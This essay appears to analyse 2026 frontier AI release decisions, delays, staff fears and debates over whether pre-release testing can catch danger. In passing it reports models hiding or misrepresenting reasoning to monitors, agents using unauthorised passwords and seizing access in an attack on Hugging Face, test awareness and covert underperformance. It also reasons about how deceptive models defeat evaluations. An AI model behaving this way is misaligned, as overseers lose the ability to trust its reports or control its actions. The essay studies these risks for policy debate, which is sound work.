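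Fable 5 is the one case in the table where a government overrode the company. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June, and eight days later it released Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had judged the version without Fable's safeguards too dangerous to release publicly. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that the public model might pose a similar risk to national security if users could easily jailbreak it.

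The government claimed to have found such a risk, and Anthropic suspended both models, as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports. Anthropic disagreed with the government's decision. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that the new rule could make frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal to develop, since so many foreigners work on them. The suspension was brief. Trump's executive order on early access, signed the week before the launch, had asked for new models 30 days before general release. Unless officials already had Fable, complying would have delayed the launch by about three weeks. But a dispute before launch would have been much less disruptive than one that cut off paying customers.

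OpenAI had more control over the timing with GPT-6 Astra. It warned on 7 August that the model might be Critical and released it 27 days later, after strengthening its training environment and safeguards. The extra checks can interrupt customers' work. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task, ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through another company's software stops.

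The delay was useful, but the timing gave outsiders almost no say. OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September, began the release on 3 September, and published the detailed results only in the system card at launch. Critics could therefore object only after OpenAI had decided, whether they thought two broken products were too little evidence of danger or three days of outside testing was too little evidence of safety. Under the assumptions in the example, publishing the card two weeks before general release would have cost about $0.25 billion.

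GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that conduct tests can stop a launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less lazy than earlier ones but worse at respecting limits. Customers quickly notice when an agent gives up but may never notice that it used a password it shouldn't have, so sales alone would have favoured releasing this model.

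Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI announced the delay on 28 September, one day before AI executives met Trump in Washington and Altman addressed the company's annual developer conference. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably have preferred to show the developers a new model, though it might also have chosen that day to announce a delay.

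Withholding GPT-6.1 also cost OpenAI fairly little because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. GPT-6.2 Astra later beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of professional work while costing less than a third as much to run, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1, customers might have had part of that improvement seven weeks earlier. Jain's statement on GPT-6.1 included no score and no minimum standard, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the replacement passed a test the withheld model had failed.

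Bloomberg reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out two days before Anthropic's shares started trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and had postponed its own listing until the next year. OpenAI therefore released its first public model rated High for speeding up AI research when investors were most likely to compare the two companies. It widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for the release. The timing doesn't make the decision wrong, but it is a good reason to want the evidence for the decision made public.

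### Anthropic's delays around its flotation

Anthropic announced its hold on new releases and its training delay in the same essay of 30 November, but for different reasons. It put general releases on hold because it had found that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern prompted the training delay, which was meant to raise the company's standard of security and alignment. Some coverage, including Johnson's, treated the two as one decision.

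The release hold is easier to justify than the training delay, since Anthropic had identified a fault and could say what would end the wait. The training delay has a less definite aim, but it comes when caution matters most, before there are any weights to steal. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time.

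A six-week delay is also a bigger concession than it used to be. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. If all work stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would give up as much progress as it would have in roughly 8 to 18 weeks a year before.

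Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November makes its motives harder to judge. The company raised $81 billion, and Tech Trenches points out that the products that would earn money that quarter came out on time, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. In its October prospectus, Anthropic had named the training delay as a risk and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and cost it revenue. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards, but the two descriptions are compatible. A prospectus has to warn investors about anything that might reduce profits, and a delay that cost nothing would be poor evidence of commitment.

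The share price is weak evidence about the delay. It fell below the flotation price on 24 November and rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. But funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy the shares by the close that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from approval of the delay.

### Staff fears and the charge of marketing

Six days before the essay, Mills (2026) reported on debates inside both companies in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models that were far stronger than anything on sale and that researchers had found difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. According to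 the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might hold back even when that cost money, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face attack proved this point, which is a good answer to employees who want to reserve the strongest models for internal use. Reserving them would also change the commercial pressure but not remove it, because a company could still use a secret model to improve its products and its next models, and neither customers nor rivals would know what it was running.

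Two dozen anonymous people can't establish what most employees think, and the most worried are the most likely to talk to a reporter. But many employees at these companies own shares or expect to, so they stand to lose money if the company stops releasing models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that Representative Greg Casar wants the public to hear from employees directly. Sworn testimony would be much better evidence than anonymous quotations, particularly if Congress could also see the test results.

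Sceptics have long suspected that warnings like these are a form of advertising. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win regulations that would favour the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei believed what they were saying. He also reported the commentator Liron Shapira's view that the staff were genuinely worried but the company was hypocritical for building the technology anyway. A warning can be sincere and still benefit the company commercially.

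Tech Trenches bases its suspicion on timing, arguing that every warning of 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Anthropic had so many of both. Between Amodei's first essay on 12 September and his second on 30 November, the company released Opus 5.5, filed its public prospectus, released Fable 5.2 and listed its shares. The second essay came 11 days after the listing, but 69 of the 80 days in that period fell within 11 days of one of these events. A warning on a day chosen at random would therefore have had an 86% chance of coming at least as close to one.

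Actions that hurt a company commercially are a better test of whether its warnings are sincere than dates are. Holding Mythos back for months gave rivals time to catch up, and withholding GPT-6.1 left OpenAI without a new flagship for its conference. A company interested only in publicity could have issued the warnings and still released the models.

Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, suspects that some of the alarm is public relations and some is genuine fear. He mainly objects that chief executives with enormous financial conflicts of interest make the decisions. He wants companies to withdraw agents with internet access until they can control them, and never to release a model unless their own people agree it is safe.

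Requiring full agreement would give every employee a veto, and a company of several thousand people would probably never release anything. A narrower rule that could work would let the head of safety impose a delay of fixed length. Only the board could lift the delay, and it would have to publish its reasons for doing so. At the price in the worked example, a two-week delay would cost the firm about 0.4% of its annual revenue.

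## Disagreement over whether testing before release is enough

People who agree on most of what has happened since GPT-5 disagree about whether developers can find the most serious dangers in time. Even a head of safety with the power to delay a launch would need to know that something was wrong before using it. Some people think nobody should build much stronger models until developers can find such dangers in time.

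### Careful companies at the frontier

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that the risk is fixed, like the odds in a roll of dice. He writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

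That doesn't explain why a cautious company should build frontier models at all, since it could avoid causing harm by staying out. Amodei answers that others can build them anyway, and a careful competitor can change how they do it by publishing safety methods and attracting the staff and customers who value them. He calls this the "race to the top". He also expects well-built models to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. The best evidence for the strategy is that OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, although it then gave the evaluators less access.

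Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. By that reasoning, if competition from Anthropic has brought those levels forward by a year, its good example has to make up for a year of lost safety work. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has influenced other companies or how much it has sped up the field.

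He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about alignment research, but a weaker one about secure test environments and rules for halting a dangerous run. Developers could have worked on both without a powerful model, and OpenAI still lacked both in July 2026.

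The risk also has to be "very small" for each model, because it accumulates across releases. If a company releases eight frontier models a year, roughly Anthropic's pace this autumn, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 3.9%.

### Learning from release

OpenAI puts more weight on what developers learn after release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers who expect a jump can only practise for it, by treating weak models with exaggerated caution. OpenAI did this when it initially withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which teaches developers how to make the next one safe. It calls its policy of learning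 from each release iterative deployment, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

The policy works well for everyday harms. OpenAI's release tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, but users noticed it within days. However, people can learn from a mistake this way only if they can see the harm and undo it, which they could not do with an engineered pathogen. They also need time to study each model, and four frontier models came out while the laboratory trial with 153 novices was still running. Developers may therefore replace a model before anyone knows how much it helped people.

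In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) disputes the assumption that AI progresses steadily. He thinks AI has already gone through several sudden changes, and that many current trends in models' behaviour would reverse once models became capable enough. If so, lessons from a weak model could be misleading about a strong one. OpenAI partly agrees, calling such lessons "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

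Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, applied similar reasoning to safety policies. Engineers at nuclear plants can quantify risk because they study a limited set of accidents that would damage the reactor core. AI could cause harm in many more ways, and nobody can collect statistics on disasters involving systems that don't exist yet. Karnofsky thought mature risk management could take decades to develop, so he opposed both halting AI until then and leaving it unrestricted in the meantime. He wanted companies to adopt rough "if a model can do this, then we will do that" commitments early and keep improving them.

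Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, suggested that critics worry less about a policy's lack of rigour and more about how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the questions it listed as open. That is a fair way to judge a first draft, but by 2026 some revisions had loosened commitments, most clearly when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Critics therefore need to ask whether each revision responds to new evidence about risk or to new competition.

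### Waiting until someone can show control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that neither careful work nor gradual learning will be enough. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. They argue that losing control of it is the default outcome, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In their view, training produces a mind that nobody designed or understands, and good behaviour in tests doesn't show what it will do once people can no longer stop it.

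Adler, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of superintelligence with space probes. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars before a craft gets there, and something they failed to anticipate seems to have destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than $100 million. Yudkowsky and Soares consider superintelligence a harder problem, because rocket engineers have a precise science to work with and a space agency can try again after a crash.

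*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) begins with a post that Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022, before OpenAI had finished training GPT-4. The post, ostensibly a joke, declared it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem. Safe releases since then are weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view because his claim is about much stronger systems.

A broader group supports a more modest position. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*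 reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right. Signatories don't have to believe that control is impossible, only that developers should demonstrate it before building superintelligence. They can also consistently support careful testing of models like GPT-5, which are well short of superintelligence.

### Defences outside the model

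Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people on all sides of this argument pay too much attention to the model. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that safety depends on how people use a model and on the protections around it. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, browser warnings and bank checks can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into those protections.

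These defences work even against models whose developers did no testing and against published weights that nobody can withdraw. But testing before release can improve them by showing the people who run them what new models can do. SecureBio found that one of Astra's answers on evading DNA suppliers' checks earned full marks, which a supplier would want to know before the model's release. Early access to Mythos and Gemini 4 Argon similarly let defenders look for flaws before attackers had the same tool.

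Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will suddenly seize control, because they expect organisations to give a system important powers only after it has proved reliable in less important work. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against this, since the agents took access that nobody had given them. But the attack also partly supports their view, because the agents got out through ordinary security flaws and OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop them.

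### The charge that the warnings are overstated

David Sacks wrote in August 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong. He said pessimists had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave its rivals far behind, whereas the leading models were performing at similar levels. His point about competition has held up fairly well, since the top companies are still only months apart, but his doubt about rapid self-improvement now looks less justified. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its rate of progress is consistent with his claim.

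Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that developing a technology safely means doing it openly rather than in secret. Nvidia profits when companies train more models, which is a reason to discount his optimism. His point about openness is still good, and it supports giving outside testers more access.

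*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, raises a more technical objection. It argues that language models only predict text, and that the parts of an agent that set goals, plan and act are conventional software that engineers can understand. This was already doubtful in 2025 and describes current agents poorly. Conventional software runs the model's commands, but the model chooses them, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face, which no engineer planned. Reinforcement learning has trained the model to choose commands that succeed.

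Sceptics could still be right about the size of the danger. Amodei made a forecast they can check, writing that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If models keep improving until September 2027 but comparable incidents still do only minor damage, and much stronger controls don't explain why, that would be a reason to trust his forecasts less.

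### OpenAI's call for limits on capability

OpenAI now accepts part of the case for waiting. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and those limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

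OpenAI's reasoning applies to aligned models as well as misaligned ones. Even a perfectly aligned system that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. People can't meaningfully supervise decisions they don't understand. A developer could therefore have a reason to stop even if its model passed every alignment test.

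The proposal is far from a working rule. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's proposed law is firmer on this. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it would let regulators block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

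In Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself lists weaknesses of perplexity, the measure OpenAI prefers. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in ability. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell only from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 while skills in mathematics and hacking emerged. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2.

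The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. A company could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to build a much more dangerous agent. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, and the limit would depend heavily on them.

### Tests of models that can fool their testers

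Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to testing has a simple mathematical form. Let d be the probability that a model is dangerous before anyone tests it, and c the share of dangerous models that the test catches. If safe models always pass, the probability that a model is dangerous after passing is:

d(1 − c) ÷ [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)]

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and safe models always pass. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, passing it lowers that chance to about 1.1%. If most dangerous models recognise the test and it catches only 10% of them, the chance is still about 9.1% after a pass. If dangerous models can always fool their testers, passing provides no information about whether a model is dangerous.

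Pessimists have good evidence that c is falling. Astra showed awareness of being tested in half of Apollo's samples at its maximum setting, and OpenAI admitted that it would probably miss covert underperformance. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman expects reading chains of thought to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Optimists can reply that conduct tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra, and that developers can combine tests with containment, activation monitoring and records of what a model did. Their reply is stronger for today's models than for a superintelligence, which might defeat all of these safeguards at once.

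Developers could measure c by having one team train hidden goals into some copies of a model and a second team try to find them, without knowing which copies had them or how many. Even if the second team found all 30 hidden goals in a trial, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10% by the rule of three, so the trial would need to be large. It would also need to be repeated for each generation of models. If the catch rate fell as models improved, Amodei should move towards stopping. If it stayed high, Yudkowsky and Soares should become somewhat less certain, though they could fairly object that a planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerges by itself.

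### Whether a company will stop itself

In September, Pachocki said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes Amodei, who is less confident in voluntary action, as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

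Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine. He describes a few unconstrained companies racing for customers and investment as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A slowdown for everyone could still be a good idea, but it would tend to preserve the leader's position, which is a reason for someone else to set the terms.

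People who trust the companies can point to the withheld GPT-6.1 and OpenAI's training pause in September, while skeptics can point to Anthropic's abandoned pledge and the OpenAI staff who let the July evaluation continue. The pauses and delays were real sacrifices, but they were short or left the company with another strong model to sell. No leading company has paused indefinitely while a rival overtook it. If one did, Karpf's side would have to take voluntary restraint more seriously. A company's defenders should stop relying on its promises if it releases a model despite a published warning from its own embedded evaluators.

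Amodei could make his own promise to stop easier to judge without waiting for either event. He could name results that would convince him nobody can build AI safely, such as a low catch rate in tests with hidden goals, and let METR report whether they had occurred.

### What restraint achieves if others continue

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this is an argument against America pausing alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. This matters because Amodei also favors continuing for the benefits of AI and because he believes people can build it safely, and neither reason depends on China. If those reasons would lead him to refuse a worldwide pause, a treaty with China would not settle the disagreement.

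Mowshowitz also thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further by themselves. An American slowdown would slow them too if they mostly follow American models, but would let them catch up and take the lead if they can advance independently. A slowdown of a year or so would provide evidence about which is true, depending on whether Chinese models stalled near the frontier or moved past it. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to provide that evidence, and Chinese developers could still learn from other American companies' models during it.

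Both men support restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Amodei also wants to coordinate with its government. He has welcomed the new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings but doesn't limit anyone's training. If China agreed to let outsiders check how its large computing centres are used, that would be much stronger evidence that a shared limit could work. A Chinese refusal to discuss such checks would support Amodei's pessimism about a pause.

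Common Dreams quotes Casar as saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." His bill with Sanders would not bind a developer in China. Someone who believes any superintelligence would escape control could still support it, since fewer attempts to build one would mean fewer chances of disaster. But for someone mainly worried about which government gets the technology first, the bill could make matters worse.

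### Models that stay inside the company

For employees who fear releasing their companies' strongest models, the obvious alternative is to keep those models in-house, which protects the public from criminals who would misuse them. OpenAI has also suggested that it might one day release technologies developed by a very risky model instead of the model itself. Patients could then get a new drug without anyone outside the company being able to query the model that designed it.

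Keeping a model internal does much less to prevent harm from the model's own actions. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. A company that withholds a model from customers because it is hard to control therefore needs a separate reason to believe its staff can use it safely.

Keeping models secret also concentrates power. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* argues that no company or small group of companies should control the economy, and that people need broad access to the tools they use. A company that kept its best model for itself could design products and run research with abilities nobody else had. Iterative deployment would also stop working as intended, because the public would be adapting to models the company had long since surpassed.

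Incident rates would help settle whether internal use is safer. A company could publish the number of serious unauthorised actions per million agent tasks, separately for staff and customers. If the internal rate were consistently lower for models of similar ability, the case for holding models back would be stronger. Companies could also disclose each frontier model in internal use, the date they finished training it, the thresholds it has reached and which outsiders have examined it. The public learns about many of these models only when a company announces a product, an employee talks to a reporter, or an agent breaks into someone else's servers.
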